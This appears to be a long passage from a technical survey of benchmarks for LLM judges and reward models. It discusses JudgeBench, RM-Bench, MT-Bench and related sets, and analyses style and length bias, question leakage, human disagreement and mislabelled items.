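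Part of this drop comes from the mix of categories. Knowledge, the weakest category for all four models on GPT-4o's pairs, makes up 57% of Claude's pairs and 44% of GPT-4o's. If gpt-oss-120b had kept its category scores from GPT-4o's pairs, the change in mix alone would have lowered its overall score to about 77%. The other five or six points plausibly reflect harder pairs, since a stronger model makes mistakes on harder questions and its wrong answers may be more convincing.

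For judges other than GPT-4o, the results on the standard set are therefore fairer than the swap between GPT-4o and Claude might suggest. These judges' scores depend on which model wrote the pairs, but that didn't affect how He and colleagues ranked them. Models trained on GPT-4o's output may still share some of its blind spots, and four open models from two developers are too few to rule that out.

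### What JudgeBench can still separate in 2026

In a 2026 comparison, Norman and colleagues reported scores of 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, with each pair judged in a single order. When they reversed the order of the responses in a separate test, each model changed its verdict on only about 2% of the pairs. A stricter rule that used both orders would therefore lower the two models' scores only slightly, and most of their gain over GPT-4o's 56.6% is real progress.

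The exact figures may be a little high. No whole number of pairs out of 350 gives 96.4% or 95.6%, so the calculation must have left some pairs out, probably those on which the judge called a tie or gave no usable verdict. Counting those pairs as errors could lower both judges' scores by a few points.

JudgeBench has little room left to distinguish the strongest judges. The scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 differ by about three pairs. Developers have since released stronger models, but even a perfect judge would score only about four points higher, and a few wrong labels could account for part of that gap.

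Further down the ranking, JudgeBench still separates judges better than RewardBench and MT-Bench do. The 21 judges range from 64.5% to 96.4% on JudgeBench, a spread of 32 points, compared with 13 points on RewardBench and six on MT-Bench. For example, three generations of OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, score 66.7%, 75.1% and 81.2% on JudgeBench, but all three score between 83.0% and 83.6% on MT-Bench. A developer choosing among cheaper judges can therefore still use JudgeBench to compare them.

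*JudgeProfile* reports a similar spread among newer models. On the JudgeBench pairs held out for testing, Kimi K3 scored 93.5%, Qwen 3.6-27B scored 90.9% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 71.4%. Size and release date are evidently poor guides to a judge's score. Qwen 3.6-27B is small enough to run on a single powerful graphics card, yet it came within three points of Kimi K3. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than its predecessor V3.2, which scored 79.1% in the comparison by Norman and colleagues, though differences in how the two teams ran the judges may explain part of the drop.

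On GPT-4o's pairs, both gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-35B scored lowest in knowledge. The results from He and colleagues imply that gpt-oss-120b got about 67% of the knowledge pairs right, compared with 88% in maths, 89% in reasoning and 93% in coding. Qwen3.5-35B got about 84% in knowledge and between 89% and 94% in the other categories. Within knowledge, gpt-oss-120b was right on 10 of the 11 business pairs and 9 of the 11 maths pairs, but on only 6 of 11 in each of biology, health, law and psychology. With 11 pairs per subject, a single verdict moves the score by nine points, so these figures can't be used to rank judges by subject. But across the four weak subjects combined, gpt-oss-120b got 24 of 44 pairs right, which is hardly better than guessing.

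Repeating the procedure with a stronger model writing the responses could make the benchmark harder again, but the supply of usable questions shrinks as models improve. Given the same number of MMLU-Pro questions, GPT-4o produced both right and wrong responses to 347 of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 233. A leading model of 2026 would probably do so for even fewer, so a new version would need harder questions as well as a new model.

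### Signs of leaked questions

Some of the progress since 2024 could come from memorization. If a judge's training data contained an MMLU-Pro question with its answer, the judge could recall the correct letter and pick the response that matches, even if it had never seen the pairs themselves.

Tan and colleagues chose LiveBench and LiveCodeBench partly because both datasets keep adding new questions, which are harder for developers to train on in advance. But the JudgeBench questions have been public since 2024 at the latest, so models trained in 2025 or 2026 may well have seen them.

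Two publications from 2026 show how common such leaks are. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, Nvidia's technical report on two open models, a language model compared training samples with benchmark questions to find samples that would give an unfair advantage. It found matches for 1,254 MMLU-Pro questions, about one in ten. The check counted both near-copies and training problems that only use the same method, so a match doesn't always give away the answer.

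If such matches were spread evenly, they would affect about 16 of the 154 knowledge pairs. A judge that remembered all 16 answers instead of guessing would get about eight more pairs right, which would raise its overall score by about two points. Leakage on that scale can't explain a rise of 20 or 30 points.

Other models may have seen far more. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test of four base models, which are language models not yet trained to be chatbots. The researchers gave each model a few examples from a benchmark and let it continue the text. Some models wrote out further test questions and answers that were not in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, together with their reference solutions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. RewardBench's coding pairs are built on HumanEval, so this leak threatens RewardBench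 more directly than JudgeBench.

Neither publication reports how many JudgeBench questions any judge has memorised. The category scores are weak evidence that memorisation isn't the main cause of the improvement. The knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a fixed public exam, so memorised answers should help most there, but o3-mini, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-35B all did worst in that category. However, judges that lacked the relevant facts would show the same pattern. A better test would apply the JudgeBench procedure to LiveBench and LiveCodeBench questions published after a judge's training ended. If the judge did much worse on those pairs than on old ones of similar difficulty, it had probably seen the old questions.

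## Style set against content: RM-Bench

GPT-4o wrote both responses in every JudgeBench pair, so the right and wrong answers look much alike. This makes JudgeBench a good test of whether a judge can find errors, but it rarely reveals a bias toward length or formatting. To test for that bias in RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite every right and wrong answer in three styles, then paired the right and wrong versions in all combinations. The wrong answer is longer or better formatted in a third of these pairs.

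### How the responses are made

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts: 129 in chat, 441 in safety, 529 in maths and 228 in code. Each prompt has one right answer and one wrong answer. The paper's text gives 183 chat prompts, and the published chat scores fit that number, so the team may have removed some prompts after testing the models.

The chat prompts come from AlpacaEval, excluding those that don't depend on facts, such as "How are you feeling today?" GPT-4o wrote the correct answers, and the team introduced factual errors to make the wrong ones. People then checked both, and the team dropped the prompt if the correct answer contained a mistake or the wrong one didn't.

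For maths and code, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the team kept one answer that passed a check and one that failed it. One programming task is to write a function that rounds to the nearest integer and rounds halves away from zero, so 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding, which turns 14.5 into 14. The program is short and tidy, and it is correct for every number that isn't exactly halfway between two integers.

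In 157 of the safety prompts, the request only sounds dangerous, such as a question about bombing an enemy base in a video game, and the wrong answer is a refusal. The other 284 are harmful requests, for which the right answer is a refusal and the wrong one comes from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B.

GPT-4o tends to write long answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists. RM-Bench uses these answers as its "detailed with Markdown" version. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make a plain-text "detailed" version, and summarised that to make a "concise" one. In chat, the three versions of the correct answer average 423, 351 and 40 tokens. The lengths differ much less in code (664, 628 and 503 tokens), because most of each answer is the program.

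Within each style, right and wrong answers have nearly the same average length. The largest differences are in the longer chat versions, where wrong answers are about 16% longer.

The three versions also differ slightly in content. In the rounding task, the longer wrong answers include the false claim that Python rounds halves away from zero, while the concise one contains only the faulty code. A judge may therefore find the error more easily in the longer versions.

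### From nine comparisons to Easy, Normal and Hard

Each prompt has a right (chosen) response and a wrong (rejected) one, each in three styles, which gives nine comparisons. Liu and colleagues arrange the results in a 3×3 matrix, with a row for each style of the chosen response and a column for each style of the rejected one. Each cell is the share of prompts on which the model gave the chosen response the higher reward.

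The cells below are invented, but their averages match the real chat scores of the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 to within half a point.

| Chosen response | Rejected: concise (%) | Rejected: detailed (%) | Rejected: detailed with Markdown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 70 | 10 | 5 |
| Detailed | 96 | 72 | 42 |
| Detailed with Markdown | 98 | 85 | 74 |

If $a_{ij}$ is the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, the three difficulty levels are

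$$\text{Easy} = \frac{a_{21}+a_{31}+a_{32}}{3}, \quad \text{Normal} = \frac{a_{11}+a_{22}+a_{33}}{3}, \quad \text{Hard} = \frac{a_{12}+a_{13}+a_{23}}{3}$$

Normal accuracy averages the diagonal cells, where both responses have the same style, and comes to (70 + 72 + 74) / 3 = 72%. Easy accuracy averages the cells below the diagonal, where the right answer has the more elaborate style, and comes to (96 + 98 + 85) / 3 = 93%. Hard accuracy averages the cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and comes to (10 + 5 + 42) / 3 = 19%.

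The same right and wrong answers appear at all three levels, so a model with no style bias should score about the same on each. The gap between Easy and Hard shows how much style affects the model's verdicts. In this example the gap is 74 points. It isn't visible in the overall average of 61%, and two models with the same average can have opposite biases.

### What a Hard score below 50% means

The Schrödinger's cat example shows how a model can get a Hard comparison wrong. URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the longer, wrong answer 4.66 and the correct one 4.48, because the extra closing phrase added about 0.19 points and the correct physics added about 0.01.

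A model that guessed would get about half of the comparisons right at every level, so one that scores well below 50% on Hard must be drawn to the wrong answers by something. If the same model does better than chance on Normal, the content isn't what misleads it, and the remaining difference is style. In the extreme case, a model that always chose the more elaborate response would score 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard.

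A Hard score near 50% is more ambiguous, because it could come from guessing or from a model that finds the error in many comparisons but picks the wrong response for its style in about as many. The Normal score helps distinguish the two, since a model that guesses would also score about 50% there.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average of the nearly 40 models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024. It scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. The scores by domain show that it was not guessing at random on Hard, even though its overall score there was close to 50%. It got 33.9% in chat, 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. The four domains count equally in the overall score, so its Hard score in safety must have been about 93%.

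In chat, maths and code, the model chose the wrong answer with the more elaborate style about twice as often as the right one. Chance can't explain this, because the margin of error on the chat score would be about eight points even if the three Hard comparisons for a prompt always had the same outcome. An inability to detect the errors can't explain it either, because in chat the model chose the right answer 80.0% of the time when both answers had the same style.

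Safety is different because one answer helps and the other refuses, which is easy to see in any style. In maths and code the errors are subtle, so even a slight preference for formatting can decide the verdict. This probably explains why Skywork did so badly on Hard for code, although the code versions differ much less in length than the chat versions.

Scoring correctness and verbosity separately did not solve the problem. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward does this, so in principle it could give a long wrong answer a high verbosity score and a low correctness score. When Liu and colleagues plotted both scores for the concise and detailed answers, right and wrong answers formed distinct groups only in safety, and largely overlapped in maths and code. Nemotron scored 56.1% on Hard, higher than Skywork but still 25 points below its own Easy score.

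### Style bias and training data

Some of the models in the comparison share a base model, Tulu 2 13B, and differ mainly in the preference pairs used to train them. Their developers took 60,000 pairs from each of four collections and used each set to train both an ordinary reward model and a DPO chatbot, whose rewards are calculated from the probabilities it assigns to responses.

| Training data | Reward model: Easy (%) | Reward model: Normal (%) | Reward model: Hard (%) | DPO model: Hard (%) |
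|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 69.2 | 61.4 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| StackExchange | 86.7 | 60.3 | 23.7 | 37.2 |
| Nectar | 61.5 | 55.5 | 45.4 | 25.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 29.5 |

The reward model trained on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for one of two chatbot answers, behaves almost like a model that follows style alone. It barely beats chance on Normal. This is plausibly because voters often preferred longer and better formatted answers, and the model learned this preference more easily than it learned to check facts. But the training data alone don't determine the bias, since the Nectar dataset produced one of the higher Hard scores among the reward models and the lowest among the DPO models.

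The Nectar reward model also shows that an overall Hard score near 50% can hide two opposite biases. Its Hard score was 15.9% in chat and 63.6% in maths, where its Easy score was only 32.1%. In maths it apparently gave plainer answers higher scores.

The DPO model trained on HH-RLHF also favored short, plain answers overall, scoring 53.6% on Easy, 63.0% on Normal and 69.6% on Hard. This bias raises its score on Hard and lowers it on Easy, so the Hard score alone would make the model look unusually resistant to style. A high Hard score is good evidence of resistance only if the Easy score is about as high.

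Length and Markdown are also the only style features the matrix varies, though others can affect a reward model's preferences. Liu and colleagues noticed that, on programming tasks, one reward model strongly preferred answers that gave code without explanation. They suspect that stock phrases such as "think step by step" can also sway reward models.

### Length correlations on MT-Bench in 2026

The RM-Bench results describe reward models from 2024. Norman and colleagues report that LLM judges in 2026 have only a very small preference for longer responses. They calculated the correlation between each judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the two responses. On MT-Bench, this correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges and below 0.005 for 17 of them. They therefore recommend that people who test judges stop treating length bias as a main concern, at least when the judges are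 given standard instructions for comparing two responses.

If the figures are right, none of the 21 judges simply picks the longer response on MT-Bench. A judge that always did so would have a correlation of about 0.8, assuming the length differences follow a bell curve, and none of them comes close to that.

A correlation near zero doesn't show that a judge ignores length, though. Longer answers are sometimes better because they cover more of the question, and a judge that agreed perfectly with the human experts would have the same correlation as the experts' own votes. The paper doesn't report that correlation. A judge with a correlation of zero would be undervaluing length if the experts tended to prefer the longer answer, and overvaluing it if they tended to prefer the shorter one.

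The MT-Bench pairs are also not designed to set length against quality. When one answer is clearly better, a judge can pick it without relying on length, so a length bias that matters only in close cases may hardly show.

The 21 published values are suspiciously small, all between 0.0004 and 0.0103. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone should typically produce correlations of around 0.02 in either direction, even if length had no influence. The judges saw the same pairs, so their chance errors would partly coincide, but the values should still be more spread out.

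The calculation may have shrunk them. Norman and colleagues showed the judges each pair in both orders. If the calculation reversed the verdict for the second order but not the length difference, any preference for long responses would cancel out. Norman and colleagues don't describe this step in enough detail to tell whether this happened. They caution that the result comes from a single set of instructions and a single measure of length, and they don't claim that the bias has disappeared.

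### Pairs rewritten to mislead the judge

A more direct test is to take a pair that a judge gets right, make the wrong answer longer and the right one shorter, and see whether the verdict changes. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* with the benchmark JudgeBiasBench, published in March. It covers 12 biases, including length and "beauty", their name for a preference for attractive formatting.

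Zhou and colleagues drew 500 pairs for each bias from HelpSteer3, a large collection of human preferences. For the length test, Gemini 2.0 Flash shortened the chosen response and lengthened the rejected one, changing the rest of the content as little as possible. For the formatting test, it made the chosen response plainer and the rejected one more attractive. The researchers then removed the rewritten pairs on which a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, no longer agreed with the human label. This left 291 pairs for length and 304 for formatting.

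Their measure, which they call the bias sensitivity rate, counts only pairs that the judge got right before the rewrite:

$$\text{Bias sensitivity rate} = \frac{\text{pairs right before the rewrite and wrong after it}}{\text{pairs right before the rewrite}}$$

A judge that was right about 200 original pairs but wrong about 50 of those after the rewrite would have a rate of 25%. The table shows some of the 18 judges tested. The last three are reward models.

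| Judge | Length (%) | Formatting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 22.2 | 46.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5 | 20.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 12.5 | 22.2 |

Qwen3-8B is the only judge in both studies. Its length correlation on MT-Bench was 0.0011, one of the lowest among the 21 judges, yet it lost 41.2% of its correct verdicts when the rewrite made length conflict with quality. The two teams used different prompts and may have run the model with different settings, since Norman's team turned off its reasoning. Even so, the difference is too large to treat a tiny correlation as proof that a judge will reject a long wrong answer.

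A judge that guessed on the rewritten pairs would lose about half of its correct verdicts, so only a rate clearly above 50%, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo's, proves a preference for the longer answer by itself. Other rewrites in JudgeBiasBench provide a better baseline for the 41.2%, because they indicate how many verdicts change merely because the text has changed. Qwen3-8B lost 12.9% of its correct verdicts when the rewrite added citations to the wrong answer and 10.6% when it added a more positive tone, so length seems to account for roughly 30 of the 41 points. By the same reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lost 3.1% and 5.5% on those two rewrites, shows a modest bias toward longer answers and a larger one toward formatting.

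Part of the effect of length may still be legitimate. People chose the better responses in HelpSteer3 partly for their detail, and shortening a response can remove what made it better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's check should have removed the worst cases. It rejected 209 of the 500 length pairs and only 103 of the 500 emotional tone pairs, which suggests that changing the length often changed the quality. But the check could also have removed pairs where length had biased Gemini's own judgment, and those may be the most misleading pairs. It is hard to say which error is larger.

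The reward models improved over time. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an update of the 2024 leader on RM-Bench, lost 46.8% of its correct verdicts to formatting, while its 2025 successor lost 20.4%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the newer series' robustness to more and better preference data. The reward model built on Qwen3-8B was also far less sensitive to length than Qwen3-8B used as an LLM judge (12.5% against 41.2%), so a reward model doesn't necessarily inherit this weakness from its underlying language model.

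All 18 judges date from 2025 or earlier. The only evidence about the strongest judges of 2026 is indirect and comes from JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made so few errors there that differences in length can't have misled them often, but the wrong response in JudgeBench rarely has the kind of stylistic advantage it has in RM-Bench's Hard comparisons.

### New reward models with the old bias

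Recent reward models can still fail badly on Hard. Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, trained several small reward models on about 40,500 pairs from HelpSteer3 to improve how a reward model condenses a whole response into one number. Reward models usually use their internal state at the last token, or an average over all tokens. AdaJudge combines these two methods with a third that gives some tokens more weight, and adjusts the mix to each prompt and response.

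| Base model and method | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, last token | 79.1 | 60.2 | 34.7 | 58.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AdaJudge | 92.2 | 66.0 | 21.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, last token | 93.6 | 74.3 | 35.0 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, AdaJudge | 91.9 | 76.7 | 43.7 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, last token | 93.1 | 73.9 | 34.8 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdaJudge | 93.5 | 76.8 | 43.0 | 71.1 |

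On the two Qwen models, AdaJudge raised the Hard score by eight or nine points and hardly changed the Easy score, as a reduction in style bias should. On Phi-3.5-mini the average also rose, but the Hard score fell by almost 14 points while the Easy score rose by 13. That model got better at comparing answers of equal style but became much more dependent on style, although Miao and colleagues present its higher average as a balanced improvement.

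The best Hard score in the table is below the 46.6% that Skywork reached in 2024. The models in the table are research models with at most eight billion parameters, trained on one dataset, so we can infer little from them about the best reward models of 2026. But their scores show that training on a recent, carefully collected set of human preferences doesn't by itself remove style bias.

To reduce the bias, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional wrong answers with features such as greater length or a confident tone, then trained reward models to score them below the right answer. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, the bias sensitivity rate across all the biases tested fell from 31.2% to 9.3%.

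The new model may have learned to penalize these features instead of ignoring them. It judged 77.2% of the original pairs correctly and 83.7% of the altered ones, although the alterations were meant to mislead it. In the additional training examples, the answer with such a feature was always wrong, so the model could choose correctly just by rejecting it. Gemini's check may explain some of the difference, because it left only altered pairs that a strong judge could get right. Separate Easy and Hard scores on RM-Bench would help settle the question, since a model that penalizes long answers should do worse on Easy. Zhou and colleagues report only its RM-Bench average, which rose from 67.3% to 70.1%.

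## Who decides which response is better

One prompt in RM-Bench asks for a recipe for Tahu Gejrot Cirebon, an Indonesian tofu dish. In one Hard pair for this prompt, the response labelled better is a one-sentence summary of the dish, while the one labelled worse lists the ingredients with measurements and explains each step. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, gave this pair to 108 language models, and all of them chose the full recipe. All 108 choices count as mistakes under RM-Bench's labels, though most people who wanted to cook the dish would probably have chosen the full recipe too.

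Whether a verdict counts as wrong depends on how a benchmark's makers decided which response is better. MT-Bench uses human preferences, as does one part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark for reward models that Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. The other part of PPE uses automatic checks, as JudgeBench does. In the Factuality domain of RewardBench 2, two language models had to agree on the labels. ContextualJudgeBench, which Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) present in *Does Context Matter?*, applies rules in a fixed order.

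| Source of the label | Benchmark | What a wrong verdict means |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench, part of PPE | The judge picked the response that a person liked less |
| Automatic check | JudgeBench, part of PPE | The judge picked the response that failed the check |
| Agreement between language models | RewardBench 2 Factuality | The judge disagreed with two other models |
| Order of rules | ContextualJudgeBench | The judge picked the response that ranks lower under the rules |

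### Human votes and human disagreement

For the human part of PPE, Frick's team took 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors type their own prompts. The votes come from 6,120 people, and the prompts are in more than 121 languages. Accuracy is the share of votes, excluding ties, that a reward model or judge matches. Even for the 2,564 maths prompts, the label is the solution the visitor preferred, whether or not it was correct.

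Frick and colleagues argue that votes on real prompts reflect how people use chatbots, and that having many voters evens out individual quirks. This averaging works well for one of their measures, which uses a reward model's scores to rank 20 chatbots and compares the result with the ranking from the votes. It doesn't help with accuracy, which compares the judge's choice with each vote separately. If 70% of voters prefer the first response in every pair, the best a judge can do is always pick that response, which matches 70% of the votes.

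People sometimes disagree about which response in an MT-Bench pair is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, reports that two human raters agreed in 81% of 479 comparisons without ties, but in only 63% of comparisons when ties were included. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters in 85% of comparisons without ties, more often than the raters agreed with each other.

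A judge can do this by picking the majority's choice, since individual raters are sometimes in the minority. Suppose a share $q$ of raters prefers the same response in every pair. Two random raters agree if both are in the majority or both in the minority, so

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.81, \quad \text{which gives } q \approx 0.89$$

If raters were equally likely to disagree on every pair, a judge that always sided with the majority would match 89% of individual votes. If raters instead all agreed on 62% of pairs and split evenly on the other 38%, two raters would still agree 81% of the time, but the best possible judge would match only 81% of votes. The highest possible judge score on MT-Bench should therefore be between 81% and 89% if each label is one person's vote. It would be higher if labels combined several votes.

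The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues compared scored between 78.8% and 85.1% on MT-Bench, so they are close to this ceiling or already at it. Human disagreement doesn't affect the labels on JudgeBench, where the same judges' scores span 32 points. Judges have improved a great deal since 2023, but MT-Bench scores hardly show it. The best score of 2026 is almost the same as GPT-4's 85% in 2023, although the two studies used different samples and treated ties differently.

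LLM judges and people probably disagree mostly on pairs of responses that are close in quality, where there may be no better response. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% when the two chatbots had similar win rates to nearly 100% when one was much stronger.

Human labels are sometimes less noisy than this. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), three people rated each of 1,994 items, and their average Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.80. The 81% agreement on MT-Bench would be a kappa of about 0.62 if raters preferred the first and second responses equally often.

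### The case for correctness before style

Tan and colleagues designed JudgeBench around the idea that people are poor judges of difficult answers. Checking a proof or a long program takes expertise and time that crowd workers often lack, so they may choose the response that sounds more plausible or is longer. Training a judge on such votes would teach it to make the same mistake, and testing it on them would reward that mistake.

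Tan's team therefore proposes that a judge should first consider whether each response follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then which style people would prefer. For example, if the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", the wrong answer "Barcelona" should rank above "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question. If two responses both address the question, the correct one should rank higher, even if it is badly written.

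The second part of PPE similarly assumes that human experts would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. Frick's team took questions from five tests with checkable answers, in general knowledge, science, maths, coding and instruction following. Four language models each answered a random selection of these questions, 32 times per question. The team dropped most questions that a model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, partly to avoid correct answers that were lucky guesses. To test LLM judges, they paired each model's correct responses with its incorrect ones.

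A judge can't do well on these pairs by preferring long responses. A rule that always picked the longer response scored 46% on average and 31% in coding. The best reward model in the main comparison, Athene-RM-70B, averaged 69%. Claude 3.5, used as an LLM judge with the better of two sets of instructions, averaged 68%.

Putting correctness strictly first makes sense when a question has one answer and everything else depends on it. For example, clear comments don't make a program better if it returns the wrong number. Strict priority makes less sense for a recipe or an explanation, where one minor slip may matter less than ten missing steps. RM-Bench gets the Tahu Gejrot pair wrong because it puts correctness strictly first on a request where completeness also matters.

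Some requests have no correct answer. In one RewardBench pair, taken from LLMBar, the request is for a creative slogan for an environmental organisation. The chosen response is "Saving Our Planet, One Step at a Time", and the rejected one is "Preserving Nature's Symphony: Harmonizing for Wildlife Conservation". The second is rejected only because ChatGPT wrote it for a slightly altered instruction. Land and Bikel consider both slogans reasonable.

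Votes from a hundred readers would be better evidence here. They would show which slogan people like, and an even split would show that the pair shouldn't count for much. The same is true of jokes, condolence letters and the tone of a customer service reply. If a product is meant to please its users, a judge that predicts their votes is useful even when it can't explain them. But preference labels also reward whatever else people like. Liu's team found that a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes scored responses mostly by length and formatting.

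### Labels that two language models agree on

The Factuality domain of RewardBench 2 covers open-ended questions that no simple program can check, so its labels are based on agreement between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Using models is much cheaper than hiring experts, and two models are less likely to make the same mistake than one is to make it.

When a shared mistake produces a wrong label, a better judge loses a point for being right. One prompt asks for a comparison of handheld computers from 1985 and 1988. The response labelled accurate gives the wrong processor for the Psion Organiser, while one of the rejected responses gives the right one. Land and Bikel consider this label debatable rather than wrong, because the rejected response compares devices from other years. But a judge that detected the processor error would have good reason to disagree with the label.

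Dropping the items on which the two models disagreed may also have left the domain with too few questions that separate a very good judge from GPT-4o, because many of those items were probably among the hardest.

### A fixed order of rules

ContextualJudgeBench tests judges on answers and summaries based on a supplied text, such as a web page or the record of a meeting. It has 2,000 pairs in eight groups of about 250. A response can be better than another in several ways here, so Xu's team set an order of priority:

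1. If one response refuses to answer, the refusal is right only if the text doesn't contain the answer.
2. If both responses answer, the one that stays closer to the text is better.
3. If both are equally faithful to the text, the more complete one is better.
4. If both are also equally complete, the more concise one is better.

Some of the labels come from existing human ratings of faithfulness, completeness or conciseness. For other pairs, a language model wrote a worse response on purpose, for example by adding unnecessary quotations to a good answer. The judges' instructions included the rules, so a wrong verdict means that the judge failed to apply them.

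The table shows both-orders accuracy, for which guessing would give 25%. SFRJudge-70B is a language model specially trained as a judge.

| Group | Better response | o1 (%) | SFRJudge-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answerable questions | Answers | 96.0 | 87.6 |
| Refusal, unanswerable questions | Refuses | 48.4 | 32.4 |
| Faithfulness, questions | Stays closer to the text | 84.4 | 60.8 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | Stays closer to the text | 59.2 | 54.8 |
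| Completeness, questions | Covers more of what matters | 48.4 | 40.8 |
| Completeness, summaries | Covers more of what matters | 63.7 | 53.4 |
| Conciseness, questions | Leaves out what isn't needed | 15.3 | 44.7 |
| Conciseness, summaries | Leaves out what isn't needed | 27.0 | 36.1 |
| Average | | 55.3 | 51.4 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had the highest average of the 20 models tested. It scored 15.3% for conciseness on questions, where the better response averages 116 tokens and the worse one 281. That score is well below chance, so o1 must often have chosen the longer response in both orders. Both judges also did much worse when refusing was right than when answering was right. Xu and colleagues suspect that judges tend to favour responses with more substance, even when it has no basis in the text.

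The later rules are hard to apply because each depends on the earlier ones. To choose the more concise answer, a judge must first establish that both responses are faithful and complete, which can mean checking every claim against thousands of words. If it wrongly concludes that the shorter answer omits a detail, it will choose the longer one. GPT-4o assessed whether six of the judges had used the right rule, based on the explanations they gave for their correct verdicts. When only verdicts that used the right rule counted as correct, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average, mostly because of the completeness and conciseness rules.

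The judges' scores rose only slightly when they received just the rule that decided the pair, so the order of rules isn't the main difficulty. They still had to compare the responses with the text, and many still changed their verdict when the responses swapped places.

MiniCheck-7B, a small specialised model that detects unsupported claims, scored 70.4% on the part of the task that tests faithfulness in summaries, 11 points above o1. Like a reward model, it scores each response separately, so guessing would get it 50%. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer judges may do considerably better.

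### How wrong labels limit a score

If a share $e$ of the labels in a set of pairs is wrong, a perfect judge scores $1 - e$. A judge that picks the truly better response with probability $a$ also gains a few points by accident, when its own mistake coincides with a wrong label. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, its expected score is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 95%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time scores 77%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 18. Wrong labels therefore matter little when comparing weak judges, but they can change the ranking of the top judges, whose scores differ by only a few points.

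To find such labels, Land and Bikel had 114 models, including six reward models, answer almost 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test taker and the properties of each question. For each item, the probability that a model of ability $\theta$ agrees with the label is

$$P = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

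Here $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ determines how strongly ability affects the result. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, so $P$ moves from $c$ for very weak models towards $d$ for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once assuming that the strongest models would always agree with the label ($d = 1$) and once assuming that they never would ($d = 0$). If the second assumption fitted better, they flagged the label as suspect.

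GPT-5.4 then reviewed the labels, using other models' arguments for and against each one. It rated 81% of the flagged labels wrong or debatable, compared with 3% of the rest. The table adds up the published counts for the four judge benchmarks. It leaves out items, mostly easy ones, on which all the language models gave the same answer.

| Benchmark | Items | Flagged | Share (%) | Part with the highest share |
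|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,126 | 86 | 4.0 | Chat (13%) |
| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 596 | 6.5 | Hard pairs in chat (32%) |
| JudgeBench | 241 | 21 | 8.7 | Knowledge (14%) |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,373 | 139 | 10.1 | Precise Instruction Following (21%) |

A flagged question may still have a correct label, because strong models can all choose the same convincing wrong answer, and GPT-5.4 may share their weaknesses. The method also flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, an expert-written science test whose labels Land and Bikel assume to be correct.

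The flagged JudgeBench pairs can't all be mislabelled. If they were, a perfect judge would score about 91%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96.4% on the larger standard set. Land and Bikel read the 12 most suspicious pairs themselves. In one, the question is how far a hawk's prey travels as it falls. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, but MMLU-Pro's key gives 198.7, and the error carried over into JudgeBench. Neither response in the pair has the right answer. In a maths pair, both responses find the correct sum, and the rejected one apparently failed only because it repeated its answer letter eight times instead of five.

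Twelve pairs are 5% of those analysed, and a judge would get some of them right by chance. The highest achievable score on JudgeBench may thus be around 95% to 98%, and the best judges of 2026 have probably reached it. Disputed labels could also explain many of the errors that these judges still make on RewardBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 4.4% of RewardBench pairs wrong, and Land and Bikel flagged about 3% of the pairs they started with.

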